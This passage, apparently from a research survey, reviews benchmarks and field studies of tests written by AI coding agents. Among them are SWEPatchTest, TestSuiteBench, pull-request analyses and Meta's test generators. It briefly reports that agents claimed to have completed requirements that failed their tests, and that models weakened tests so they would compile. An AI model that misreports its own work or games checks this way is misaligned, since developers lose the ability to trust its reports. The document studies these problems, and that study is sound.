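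To measure the effect on repairs, the study took 1,104 fail-to-pass tests from four test generators. A language model produced plausible but wrong variants of each reference fix, and the researchers counted how many variants each test accepted that the developers' own test rejected. They called the half of the tests that accepted the most wrong variants "lax" and the other half "rigorous". They then gave an agent running GPT-5-mini each test with its bug report and asked it to fix the bug.

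| Test given to the agent | Bugs fixed without the test | Bugs fixed with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 69.5% | 69.5% |

All of the benefit came from the rigorous half of the tests. The 8.5-point gain is approximate because the agent ran only once per case, but the same pattern appeared for all four generators. The researchers split the tests at the median, so the experiment does not measure how common lax tests are in absolute terms.

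Lax tests are a particular problem when an agent writes a test and a fix together. In the same study, such an agent failed to fix 166 issues. In 80 of these (48%), its test met the fail-to-pass requirement but also passed on the agent's wrong fix, so the agent stopped working. All 80 tests would count as successes on SWT-Bench.

The test and the fix were also both wrong for 19.9% of the issues, almost twice the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. The study attributes this to a shared misunderstanding of what the program should do. Some of the overlap may instead arise because a confusing bug report makes both the test and the fix harder to write.

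### Testing the tests on thousands of patches

Two recent benchmarks evaluate generated tests against more than the reference fix. *SWE-Mutation*, published in 2026 by Sun, Zhao and colleagues, has 800 tasks in ten programming languages and 2,636 mutants created by coding agents, about three per task. A generated suite must meet the fail-to-pass requirement and is also run on the task's mutants. The mutants can expose a lax suite, but the benchmark has no correct fixes other than the reference, so it can't detect a suite that is too strict.

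The other benchmark, from October 2026, contains both correct and wrong patches. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects patches that coding agents wrote while trying to fix 619 issues, also in ten languages. The agents used 23 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The researchers labeled a patch correct if it passed the project's official tests and wrong if it failed, and removed near-duplicates. This left 82,579 patches, of which 27,749 were correct and 54,830 wrong, an average of about 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per task.

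Correct patches for the same issue can change very different parts of the code. In one issue, the database Redis received a number in scientific notation where it expected an ordinary integer. One correct patch changed how a script formats the number, while another changed a condition in a separate number-conversion library. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value would accept both, but one that requires the code to call a particular function could reject one of them.

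The benchmark runs each generated suite on the faulty code, the reference fix and every collected patch. A suite accepts a patch if all its tests pass and rejects it if at least one test fails reliably. Timeouts and similar problems earn no credit either way. Lu and colleagues calculate four main scores:

reference recognition = tasks where the suite fails on the faulty code and passes on the reference fix ÷ all tasks

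wrong-patch detection = average over all tasks of (wrong patches rejected ÷ wrong patches)

correct-patch acceptance = average over all tasks of (correct patches accepted ÷ correct patches)

joint validation = tasks where the suite recognizes the reference, rejects every wrong patch and accepts every correct patch ÷ all tasks

Reference recognition is essentially the SWT-Bench score. Wrong-patch detection means little by itself, because a suite that always fails would score 100% on it and 0% on acceptance.

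Twelve combinations of model and agent wrote tests, mostly with the agent that the model's own developer provides. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Reference recognition | Wrong-patch detection | Correct-patch acceptance | Joint validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
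| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |
| GLM-5.3 | 38.77% | 85.36% | 53.55% | 3.72% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests recognized the reference fix on 367 of the 619 tasks but met every condition on only 57. On at least five in six of the tasks that SWT-Bench would count as successes, the tests gave a wrong verdict or no verdict on at least one patch.

The ranking at the top is uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over the two Claude models in joint validation is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 7% to 11%. Claude Opus 5 recognized more reference fixes than GPT-5.6 Sol and accepted many more correct patches, while detecting almost as many wrong ones.

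Comparing Claude Opus 5 with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, gives limited evidence about progress. Opus 5 wrote stricter tests, but on this benchmark they were not clearly better at distinguishing correct patches from wrong ones. Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.12% of wrong patches and accepted 76.47% of correct ones. With Opus 5's tests, the rejection rate for wrong patches was about 12 points higher, and the acceptance rate for correct ones was about 10 points lower. The harmonic mean of the two rates, which Lu and colleagues use as a balanced score, barely changed, from 75.3% to 75.1%. Joint validation rose from 5.49% to 7.11%, a difference of ten tasks.

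### A test for the Caddy web server

One task concerns the web server Caddy, whose `default_bind` setting specifies which network addresses the server listens on. According to the bug report, a user who listed several addresses got an error at the second one, and the server did not start. The fix had to allow several addresses while still letting individual sites override the setting.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test that failed on the faulty code and passed with the reference fix. Lu and colleagues then examined two patches that the test misjudged:

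- **A wrong patch that the test accepted.** The official tests check the order of the addresses, but the generated test ignored it.
- **A correct patch that the test rejected.** The generated test required an error if `default_bind` had no addresses at all, and the official tests have no such requirement.

The bug report mentions neither the order nor the empty setting. The generated test required one particular result for the empty setting, although nobody had settled what the result should be. This is the same kind of mistake as the shop's test of a negative total. The failure to check the order is easier to excuse, since a reader of the report would not know that the order mattered. Across all the patches for this task, the test rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

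### How much the 9.21% figure means

Several features of the benchmark push the joint validation score down.

**Lu and colleagues removed easy tasks.** Of 1,144 initial tasks, 849 passed an audit in which a language model rated the quality of the official tests. They then dropped tasks whose bug a panel of models could consistently reproduce. This step and a manual review removed another 230 tasks. If those tasks had been kept and GPT-5.6 Sol had met every condition on all of them, its joint validation score would have been 34%. That is a generous upper limit, because reproducing a bug is much easier than judging every patch correctly. The panel also included models related to those under evaluation, so the remaining tasks were partly chosen because such models had failed on them.

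**Joint validation requires a suite to judge every patch correctly.** If a suite judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would judge all 133 correctly only about 26% of the time. At 98% accuracy, the figure would be 7%. Adding more patches would lower the score without any change in the tests. Joint validation can therefore compare models on the same patches, but it does not measure the share of suites that are useful.

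Real errors are not independent, because a single assertion can determine whether many patches pass. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted only half of the correct patches on average, far below 98% accuracy, yet they judged every patch correctly on 9% of tasks. The errors must therefore be concentrated in some test suites, with very few in others.

**The official tests supply the labels.** If these tests are too weak, some patches labeled "correct" are actually wrong, and a good suite loses credit for rejecting them. This is a concern because 342 of the 619 tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, where *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports a 64.7% success rate at strengthening the official tests. *SWE-ABS* also found that about one in five patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests were wrong. If the same were true here, a perfect suite would accept about 80% of the patches labeled correct, still well above GPT-5.6 Sol's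 50.20%. The audit probably also removed some of the weakest official tests.

Wrong-patch detection and correct-patch acceptance are averages, so unlike joint validation, they do not automatically fall as the number of patches grows. This makes them better evidence that the tests have a real problem, which is mainly that they are too strict. Some of this strictness comes from suites that failed to recognize even the reference fix. But even if those suites accepted no correct patches, the remaining suites, which met the fail-to-pass requirement, still rejected an average of at least 15% of the other correct patches.

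The results also vary with the source of the tasks. On tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6 Sol recognized the reference fix 87% of the time and scored 16.17% on joint validation. On DeepSWE, a collection of longer tasks, the model's tests rejected 97% of wrong patches but also about two-thirds of correct ones, and it scored 2.73% on joint validation. DeepSWE has fewer correct patches per task, so the rate at which the tests accept correct patches is less certain.

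### Using the tests to choose between patches

An agent that writes several possible fixes can use its tests to help discard the bad ones, even if the tests are imperfect. Mündler and colleagues tried this in 2024 with SWE-agent. Among the fixes that passed the agent's own tests, 47.8% were correct, more than double the share among all its fixes. However, this filtering discarded 80% of the correct fixes.

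The newer tests appear to waste less. Imagine 100 patches, half of them correct, and suites that perform at the average rates in SWEPatchTest:

| Model that wrote the tests | Correct patches kept, out of 50 | Wrong patches kept, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38 | 13 |

Opus 4.8's tests would raise the share of correct patches from 50% to about 75%, and the other two models' tests would raise it to just over 80%. Opus 5 would be a better choice than GPT-5.6 Sol for most purposes, despite its lower joint validation score, because it keeps eight more correct patches and only one more wrong one. Opus 4.8 would suit a project where a person reviews every patch and losing a correct fix is a serious problem.

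Lu and colleagues also used the scores to choose training examples, which roughly tripled a smaller model's joint validation rate, but only to 3.88%. GPT-6 Astra supplied some of the patches but wrote none of the tests, so the results do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

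## Benchmarks of complete test suites written from specifications

Tests for a new program have to cover its whole specification, rather than the single failure described in a bug report, and they have to be written without finished code to run. TestSuiteBench, which Egashira and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how well coding agents write such tests. The same agents also write the program from the same specification, so the benchmark can compare how well they build software with how well they test it.

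### How TestSuiteBench works

The programs come from an earlier benchmark, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026), in which agents try to rebuild 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference tests used to grade the results. It could read the source code, and it repeatedly measured its coverage and added tests for code it had not yet executed. Each test runs a program on some input and checks its output, such as printed text or a new file, so these are tests of whole programs and not unit tests in the strict sense.

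Egashira and colleagues kept 165 of the programs, which have 944 reference tests each on average. They built the rest of the benchmark with a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol:

1. The agent wrote a specification of 10 to 50 sections, based on the reference tests. It had to explain every tested behavior well enough for someone to build a passing program from the document alone.
2. An algorithm matched each section with a few reference tests that check the behavior it describes.
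3. For each match, the agent made a mutant by changing the source code so that it broke that requirement and, ideally, failed only that test.
4. In trial runs, an agent built a program and a test suite from the specification. A model judged whether the specification was to blame for each failure, and unclear passages were rewritten.

The finished benchmark has 12,130 mutants, about 74 per program, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test. In the shop example, such a mutant might charge 5 for an order of exactly 50 but do everything else correctly.

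This method can produce mutants that are too narrow to be realistic. For hostctl, a tool that links website names to network addresses, one trial mutant failed only if a test used the same three made-up names as the reference test. So the researchers told the agent to change the underlying logic. The new mutant kept only the first of three names, whatever they were, so any test that added three names and checked for all of them would catch it.

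An agent under evaluation has up to six hours to write the tests and up to six hours to write the program, both without internet access. When it writes the tests, it sees only the specification. It is told that the suite will undergo mutation testing and should kill every mutant that violates the specification.

### Results for tests and programs

Claude Opus 5 wrote the strongest suites, which killed 55.5% of the mutants, compared with 50.1% for GPT-6 Astra's. The share of valid tests was 96.1% for Opus 5 and 94.3% for Astra. Their programs passed 91.8% and 92.7% of the reference tests, respectively. Across the agents in the study, 88% of the tests were valid and the programs passed 82% of the reference tests.

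Some agents did more than the instructions asked for. They wrote a trial version of the program to run their tests on, and a few even made their own mutants. A script searched the records of four agents for signs of this:

| Model | Mutation score | Specifications for which it wrote a trial program, out of 165 | Specifications for which it made mutants, out of 165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 149 | 33 |
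| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 102 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 58 | 4 |

Opus 5 did both most often and had the highest score, but four models are too few to show that the extra work helped. Sol rarely wrote trial programs but still did much better than DeepSeek, which wrote 58.

Combining the suites of several models adds little because the models mostly miss the same mutants. The suites from Opus 5, Sol and Gemini together killed 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for the Opus 5 suite alone. (The second figure is slightly below 55.5% because it pools all the mutants instead of averaging over programs.) All three suites killed the same 25% of the mutants, and 41% survived all three.

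### What the suites missed

Most agents wrote far fewer tests than the reference suites contain. On a subset of 30 programs, Sol wrote 3,789 tests, or about 126 per program. Scores tended to be higher for programs where the number of generated tests was closer to the number in the reference suite. Scores tended to be lower for longer specifications, though this relationship was weak.

Suite size is only part of the explanation, because Opus 5 wrote about as many tests as the reference suites contain and still missed almost half the mutants. Egashira and colleagues examined several mutants to find out why. Three of their examples come from ast-grep, a tool that searches source code for patterns:

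- **Several files.** The specification allows a search of more than one file, but the mutant ignores the second. Opus 5 tested a search of two files and caught the fault. Sol only ever searched one file at a time.
- **A pattern without a path.** The mutant fails to find `await`, a JavaScript keyword, when the user doesn't say where to search. Opus 5 tested `await` only in Python, and its related JavaScript test named a file. Sol did not test `await` at all.
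- **The wrong script.** The program can write a script that completes half-typed commands in Elvish, a program for entering commands. The mutant writes the script for a different one, Zsh. Opus 5 requested the Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, which is also true of the Zsh script.

A fourth example comes from cmatrix, which fills the screen with falling characters. The mutant stops if the user asks for all characters in bold. Opus 5 tried that option, while Sol tried a similar one that makes only some of the characters bold.

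In the first two ast-grep examples and in cmatrix, the suite that missed the fault lacked a necessary input or combination of inputs. Opus 5's Elvish test used the right input but had a weak assertion. The researchers describe missing combinations as a common pattern, which agrees with the BlindSpotEval results for Java functions. They do not report how many surviving mutants had each cause.

Combinations are particularly hard for a test writer. A programmer can write one general rule for reading a list of files that covers two files, ten files and files in different languages, but a tester has to think of each case that might behave differently.

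### Clearer expected results and vaguer specifications

Egashira and colleagues tested whether agents scored low because they left out tests when the specification didn't make the right result clear. They gave Sol the reference program along with the specification, so that it could run any command and see the output. Its validity rate rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol used the program to correct its expected results but tested hardly any more of the behaviors that mattered. This is good evidence that unclear specifications were not Sol's main problem, but it doesn't establish the same for Opus 5, which writes many more tests and might have made better use of the program.

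Replacing the specification with the developers' own documentation had a much larger effect. On the 30 programs with the most extensive documentation, Sol's results were:

| | Benchmark's specification | Developers' documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 3,789 | 2,274 |
| Validity rate | 86.7% | 75.4% |
| Mutation score | 25.5% | 4.0% |

The drop to 4.0% is mostly due to missing information. The benchmark's specification describes the behaviors that the reference tests check and the mutants break. Developers' documentation leaves out many of these behaviors, so nobody working from it can be expected to test them. The result is still a warning for practice, since few real projects have specifications as complete as the benchmark's.

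Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, found a similar problem with requirements that developers had written themselves. Their benchmark has 5,086 requirements from eight projects, each written as a short scenario. One for the shop might read, "Given an order of 50, when the customer checks out, then shipping is free." The agent sees the scenario and the names of the functions involved, but not the code that implements the behavior. The researchers then compare its test with the one the project's developers wrote for the same scenario.

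The agent with the highest pass rate, Codex running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, wrote a passing test for 82.8% of the scenarios. For only 33.8% of the scenarios, the test also killed every mutant that the developers' test killed. This standard is strict, because a test fails if it misses even one of those mutants, but it compares models with people, which TestSuiteBench does not do. Between 90% and 99% of the passing tests that missed such mutants did so where the scenario was vague about the setup or did not state the expected result. The developers presumably knew these details from working on the project.

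More expensive models did not solve the problem. Qi and colleagues ran Codex with three models, each costing about five or six times as much as the one before. The share of tests that met the strict standard was 28.3% with the cheapest model, 33.8% with the second and 31.3% with the most expensive. Generating three tests per scenario and counting only the best raised the share by 9 to 10 percentage points, but a developer would need a way to tell which was best.

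### Testing one requirement at a time

A specification with dozens of sections tests an agent's thoroughness as well as its skill. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces most of the need for thoroughness by giving agents one requirement per task. It has 291 requirements from 13 Python projects. The agent also sees the project's code and a reference implementation, but is told to treat the written requirement as the standard.

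The agent writes a general check and a set of inputs to run it on. For the shop, the check could be "every order of 50 or more ships free", with orders of 49, 50 and 60 as the inputs. The researchers run the result on three kinds of code:

- the correct implementation
- a version that violates the requirement in a way the project's existing tests do not catch
- at least one alternative that differs from the reference but still meets the requirement

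The four agents missed the violation in 18–35% of the tasks. Even the worst of them did better than the best result on TestSuiteBench, where Opus 5 missed 44.5% of the mutants. This suggests that the shortfall on TestSuiteBench comes more from having to cover a whole specification than from an inability to test individual requirements. The comparison is rough because the projects and agents differ and Zhong and colleagues supplied a reference implementation. However, their violations had already escaped the projects' own tests, which should make them harder to catch.

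SpecGuardBench also detects overly strict checks, which TestSuiteBench can't. In 15–27% of the tasks, the agent's check rejected code that met the requirement, often because the check copied some detail of the reference implementation. Counting both kinds of error, no agent got more than 63% of the tasks right. TestSuiteBench has only one correct program per specification, so a test that demands an incidental detail of that program counts as valid. Agents normally can't see the program, but Sol could copy such details when it had access to it. Some of the rise in Sol's validity rate may therefore have come from overly strict tests.

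When Zhong and colleagues used the version that violated the requirement as the reference implementation, every agent's success rate fell by 19 to 31 points. The resulting checks accepted the violation or rejected the correct code. Faulty code can mislead an agent even when the agent has a written requirement and is clearly told to follow it.

A third benchmark, *SpecEngineeringBench* (Zhang, 2026), combines broad requirements with recorded defects from real projects. Seven agents received functional requirements for 100 tasks from 78 Python projects but were not told where to look for problems. Their tests had a pass rate of 91.47% and covered 80.48% of the relevant changes, but their fail-to-pass rate was 26.36%. The defects were not chosen for failing a single test, so the gap between validity and fault detection is not limited to TestSuiteBench's mutants.

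### Building and testing compared

Egashira and colleagues conclude from the gap between their two main results that agents "can build software they cannot verify". The programs pass 82% of the reference tests, while even the best suites kill fewer than 60% of the mutants.

The claim that agents can build the software overstates their ability. A typical mutant counts as faulty even though it passes 99.9% of the reference tests, failing just one of about 944. A program that passes 92% fails about 75. Those failures may have only a few causes, but Yang and colleagues caution that even one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. When they published ProgramBench in May 2026, no model had rebuilt any program well enough to pass every test. Those agents had the original program and its documentation, but not the detailed specifications that TestSuiteBench supplies.

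Other work on larger assignments shows how far a good average can be from a finished product:

- Xuan (2026), in *SWE-CoWork*, placed agents in a simulated company where they had to gather requirements from colleagues. The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Giving agents all the requirements at the start raised the pass rate by about 16 points for two models, including GPT-6 Astra, but did not increase the number of completed assignments.
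- Lv (2026), in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, used 43 tasks from mature business software. Most agents scored between 52 and 78 points, but the best delivered everything required in only 14% of the tasks.

Pass rates on TestSuiteBench are also higher because its specifications were written to match the reference tests. In many coding benchmarks, some tests depend on details that the task description never mentions, such as the name of a constant. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined one such benchmark, SWE-Milestone, and found that units of code with a hidden dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. Benchmarks whose creators had screened or written the tasks to fit their tests, as Egashira and colleagues did, had almost no such gaps. An agent working from an ordinary specification would probably build a less accurate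 program, although it would write weaker tests too.

The mutants are unusually hard to catch, so the claim that agents cannot verify software is also too strong. The reference suite kills them by design, but most of them fail only one of its tests. A random half of the reference tests would kill only about 57–64% of the mutants, so Opus 5's 55.5% is close to what half of a very thorough suite would achieve. This score does not mean that Opus 5's suite would miss 44.5% of ordinary programming mistakes, many of which would make dozens of tests fail.

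Hard mutants are still a sensible choice. A mistake that breaks dozens of tests rarely survives until release, so an extra test is most valuable if it catches a mistake that few other tests would. But the reference suite's perfect score is a poor standard for judging the agents, because the suite's author could read the source code and the researchers chose the mutants to match its tests. Nobody has measured how many of these mutants an expert would catch from the specification alone, so it is unclear how far below a good human tester the agents are.

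The pass rate and the mutation score are roughly comparable because each mutant is linked to one reference test. The pass rate is the share of tested behaviors that the agent's program gets right. The mutation score estimates the share in which the agent's test suite would catch a bug, based on a sample spread across the specification. For Opus 5, these figures are about 92% and 55%. Part of this gap is expected, since one general rule in a program can produce many correct behaviors that a suite has to check separately. Uneven sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and the gap persists even though the agents had detailed requirements and knew how the researchers would grade them.

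Agents implement many more of the requirements in a detailed specification than their own tests check. This matters most when the program is changed later. If another agent edits Opus 5's program and breaks one narrow requirement, there is a substantial chance that every test will still pass.

TestSuiteBench grades agents' programs with the reference tests and grades the generated tests on the reference program and its mutants, so it doesn't measure whether an agent's tests would catch the mistakes in the first version of its own program. An agent that misreads a requirement may write the same misreading into both its program and its tests. The suite would then catch fewer of the agent's mistakes than its mutation score suggests. Xuan's results are more direct evidence that agents overlook their own mistakes, since 31% of the requirements that agents reported as completed failed the tests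 for those requirements.

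## Observations of tests written by coding agents and used in companies

In the benchmarks covered so far, writing tests was the assigned task. Coding agents also write tests while doing other work, such as fixing a bug, and often decide for themselves whether to write any. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 recorded attempts to fix issues from SWE-bench Verified.

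The study includes 3,000 public records of six models that each tried all 500 issues. The models used mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent whose only tool is a command line. Its prompt advises the model to test edge cases but lets the model decide whether and how to do so. The study counted new Python files whose names mark them as tests.

| Model | Issues resolved | Issues with new test files | Assertions per issue | Printed values per issue |
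|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 5.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | not counted | not counted |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 6.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.5 | 17.4 |

(The last two columns cover only issues for which the model wrote test files.)

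GPT-5.2 resolved almost as many issues as Claude Opus 4.5 while writing hardly any test files. It may still have tested its work by running the project's existing tests or typing checks directly on the command line, which the count doesn't include.

The last two columns suggest that the models used the files largely to see what the program was doing. The five models with enough test files to analyze wrote 44,196 statements that print a value and 8,796 assertions, or about five prints for every assertion. Most of the prints showed a result or an intermediate value. In the shop example, `print(shipping(50))` displays the fee for the model to read, while `assert shipping(50) == 0` checks it. A print can't fail because of a wrong value, so a file containing only prints would protect the code no better than `test_no_assertion` if it were added to the project's test suite.

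The assertions themselves were fairly strict. In each model's files, between 52% and 60% of them required an exact value.

### Prompts that encourage or discourage test files

For the other 2,000 attempts, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to ask two models to write at least one new test file per issue and to tell two others to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Issues where the model started or stopped writing test files as told | Resolved with original prompt | Resolved with new prompt | Change in input tokens |
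|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

Writing new test files made little measurable difference to whether these models fixed an issue. The number of resolved issues changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Kimi used about half as many input tokens when told not to write new test files.

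A modest benefit is still possible, since the 95% confidence intervals allow for a loss of up to 32 issues for Kimi and 29 for DeepSeek. Each model tried each issue only once per prompt, and results vary between attempts. GPT-5.2's total stayed at 359, but it resolved 27 new issues and failed on 27 it had resolved before. The models could also still check their work in other ways, so the experiment does not show what would happen without any testing.

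The study also does not show whether the tests would be useful as lasting checks, because it did not run the agents' test files on mutants or on later versions of the code. A test that contributes nothing to the original fix could still catch a later mistake.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), an agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each of three small Python services five times from written specifications, writing its own tests each time. The researchers then ran these tests on versions of the services that each contained one of 46 seeded faults. All 15 of the agent's programs were correct, and its tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average.

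In one service, a customer could safely retry a payment because the program recognized the repeated request. The specification required it to recognize repeated requests by customer account. A seeded fault made it use the login session instead, so it could miss a retry made after the customer logged in again. The agent implemented the rule correctly every time but never tested it.

A second copy of the model, which had not seen the first one's work, caught 90.6% of the faults with tests written from the specification alone. It caught 95.4% when it could add tests after seeing the code and some surviving mutants. The agent's own tests therefore missed faults that could be caught by working from the specification. The experiment used only three small services, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger programs, and the best score on TestSuiteBench was much lower.

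### Tests in pull requests

Most of the test files in those experiments never reached a real project, whereas pull requests show which tests developers keep. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) cautions that test files in a pull request are not necessarily good, so the content of the tests matters more than their number.

The largest comparison is *Testing with Coding Agents*, which covers 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java projects between January 2025 and April 2026. Agents took part in 18,375 of them. The rest show no trace of an agent, though some developers may have used one.

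Of the tests added with an agent's help, 6.4% had no assertion (an explicit check of the result), compared with 10.6% of the developers' tests. The difference remained among tests of similar length within the same project. It may partly reflect coding style, since developers more often put assertions in separate helper functions, where the study did not count them. Among tests with at least one assertion, the average number per test in a typical project was almost identical, at 2.39 for agents and 2.36 for developers.

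The two groups differed more in how they treated existing tests. In a typical project, pull requests with an agent were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a test, but 5 to 8 points less likely to modify one and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one. If developers don't compensate by updating and deleting more tests themselves, outdated tests could accumulate, including fault-enforcing ones. The study did not follow the projects long enough to show whether this happens.

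*Beyond Test Presence* used a program to compare about 180,000 Python test files from agents with 25,000 from developers. It classed 85.4% of the agents' assertions as strong, compared with 88.1% of the developers'. A strong assertion might require a specific value, while a weak one might require only that a value exist. The program could not classify 11.6% of the agents' assertions, compared with 1.5% of the developers'. The remaining assertions, about 3% of the agents' and 10% of the developers', were weak, so the developers' small lead in strong assertions depends on how one treats the unclassified ones.

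The agents' files also contained more kinds of unusual input, such as zero, an empty list or a missing value, with an average of 0.62 kinds per file compared with 0.32 for developers. This suggests that developers leave out such inputs at least as often as models do, although longer files have more room for them. However, the agents' files also had more features that can make a test's outcome vary from run to run, such as dependence on outside files.

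*Testing with AI Agents* (2026) likewise found that agents' tests contained more assertions than human tests, and that both kinds of test raised coverage by similar amounts. It did not measure whether the extra assertions catch more faults, and leaves that to future mutation testing.

Agents do not always test the code they change. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by agents. Of those that changed the program itself, 49.6% also changed tests. For a subset of merged pull requests that changed both, the researchers ran each project's tests with and without the agent's test changes. Those changes increased coverage of the changed program lines in 23 of 64 Java pull requests (36%) and 136 of 605 Python ones (22%).

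In Java, existing tests often covered all the changed lines already, so new tests could not increase coverage. That was rare in Python, where most pull requests without a coverage gain added tests that reached no more of the changed lines. Coverage was weakest in error-handling blocks, where tests missed 86% of the new lines in Java and 81% in Python, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. This agrees with BlindSpotEval's results for catch blocks. Dipongkor and colleagues did not compare agents with developers. *Testing with Coding Agents* did, and found no significant difference in how well the two groups covered their changes in the Java projects it could run.

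These studies show only that agents' tests look much like developers' tests, and in some respects slightly better. None of them measured how many faults the tests catch.

### Mocks

A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a database or a payment service. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a test that uses one shows only that the code works with the stand-in. Suppose the shop's function reads the free-shipping threshold from a database. A test can replace the database with a mock that always returns the number 50. If the real database returns the text "50" instead, the function crashes when it compares that text with the order total, but the test still passes.

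Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, analyzed 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Agents also used a narrower range of stand-ins, while other contributors more often wrote "fakes", simplified but working versions of a component.

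The evidence that agents overuse mocks is weaker than these figures suggest. The study did not assess whether each mock was necessary, and a commit that adds many tests has more chances to include one. It also combined projects with different habits. In projects where agents were more active, the gap narrowed to 36% against 28%. *Testing with Coding Agents*, which compared tests within the same Java projects, found no significant difference in how often a new test creates a mock, though its estimate was imprecise. Hora and Robbes recommend that developers add advice on mocks to agents' instruction files.

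### A database system that models had not seen

A company's private code is usually absent from the models' training data. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Generated Unit Tests* (Bekmyradov, 2026) compared the tests that models wrote for two C++ database systems, SAP HANA, a large commercial system with private code, and LevelDB, a small open-source one. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder either extended a partial set of human tests or wrote a whole suite from the source code.

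| Project and task | Best line coverage | Best mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| LevelDB | 82.69% (GPT-5, extending human tests) | 100% |
| SAP HANA, extending human tests | 77.33% | 39.54% |
| SAP HANA, writing a whole suite | 62.11% | 25.14% |

On LevelDB, the generated tests' best mutation scores were up to 50 percentage points higher than those of the human-written tests. On SAP HANA, the generated tests did substantially worse than the human-written ones, but the size of the gap is unknown because SAP keeps its own scores confidential.

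Memorization may have helped on LevelDB, but the comparison can't show how much, because SAP HANA is also far larger and its parts depend on one another in ways that are hard to infer from one file. Missing information clearly contributed to the low scores. When the researcher added header files, which describe the other components the code uses, line coverage for whole suites rose by 10 to 15 points and mutation scores rose by a factor of 1.5 to 4.4. These findings suggest that results from small public projects are a poor guide to what a company should expect on a large private system.

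Many of the tests for SAP HANA did not compile at first. Returning the error messages to the model for several rounds raised the share that compiled two- to threefold, and to as much as 99% for GPT-5. But over the rounds, the models increasingly got tests to compile by making them less effective, which a company would miss if it counted only working tests.

### Meta's systems and the limits of acceptance

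Meta has used language models to generate tests for several years. Its first such system, TestGen-LLM, looks for code that existing tests do not execute. Sion and April write that the system accepts a new test only if it builds, passes reliably and raises coverage, and that most candidates fail at least one of these conditions. A later system, ACH, creates mutants that represent particular kinds of faults and then generates tests that kill them.

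Both systems write hardening tests, which guard against later mistakes. TestGen-LLM's three conditions filter out broken and redundant tests, but they do not ensure that a test can find a bug. For example, `test_no_assertion` would meet all three conditions if the shop's function had no existing tests.

Companies often report how many generated tests their engineers accept. Acceptance shows that an engineer found a test sensible enough to keep, but the engineer decides before the test has had a chance to catch anything. Developers accepted every test in the merged Java pull requests, including roughly 8,000 agent-written tests with no explicit check. An accepted test may never fail, either because nobody breaks the code it covers or because it would not detect the breakage, and the acceptance rate does not distinguish these cases.

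Becker and colleagues estimated how often hardening tests fail by using TestGen-LLM and ACH to generate tests for code as it stood before a change, then running those tests on the changed code. About 1% of the tests failed, which overstates how often such tests find bugs because many changes are meant to alter behavior. The failure rate rose to 2% when the researchers dropped TestGen-LLM's requirement that a test raise coverage, so this requirement may exclude some useful tests.

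Their main interest was in catching tests, which should fail on a faulty change. They tried two ways of writing them. One treats the change as if it were a bug and looks for a test that tells the old code from the new. The other has several steps:

1. A model infers the purpose of the change from the code, its title and its summary.
2. It lists mistakes that a programmer might make while carrying out that purpose.
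3. It creates mutants of the old code that contain those mistakes.
4. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the mutants.
5. The system runs the tests on the actual change.

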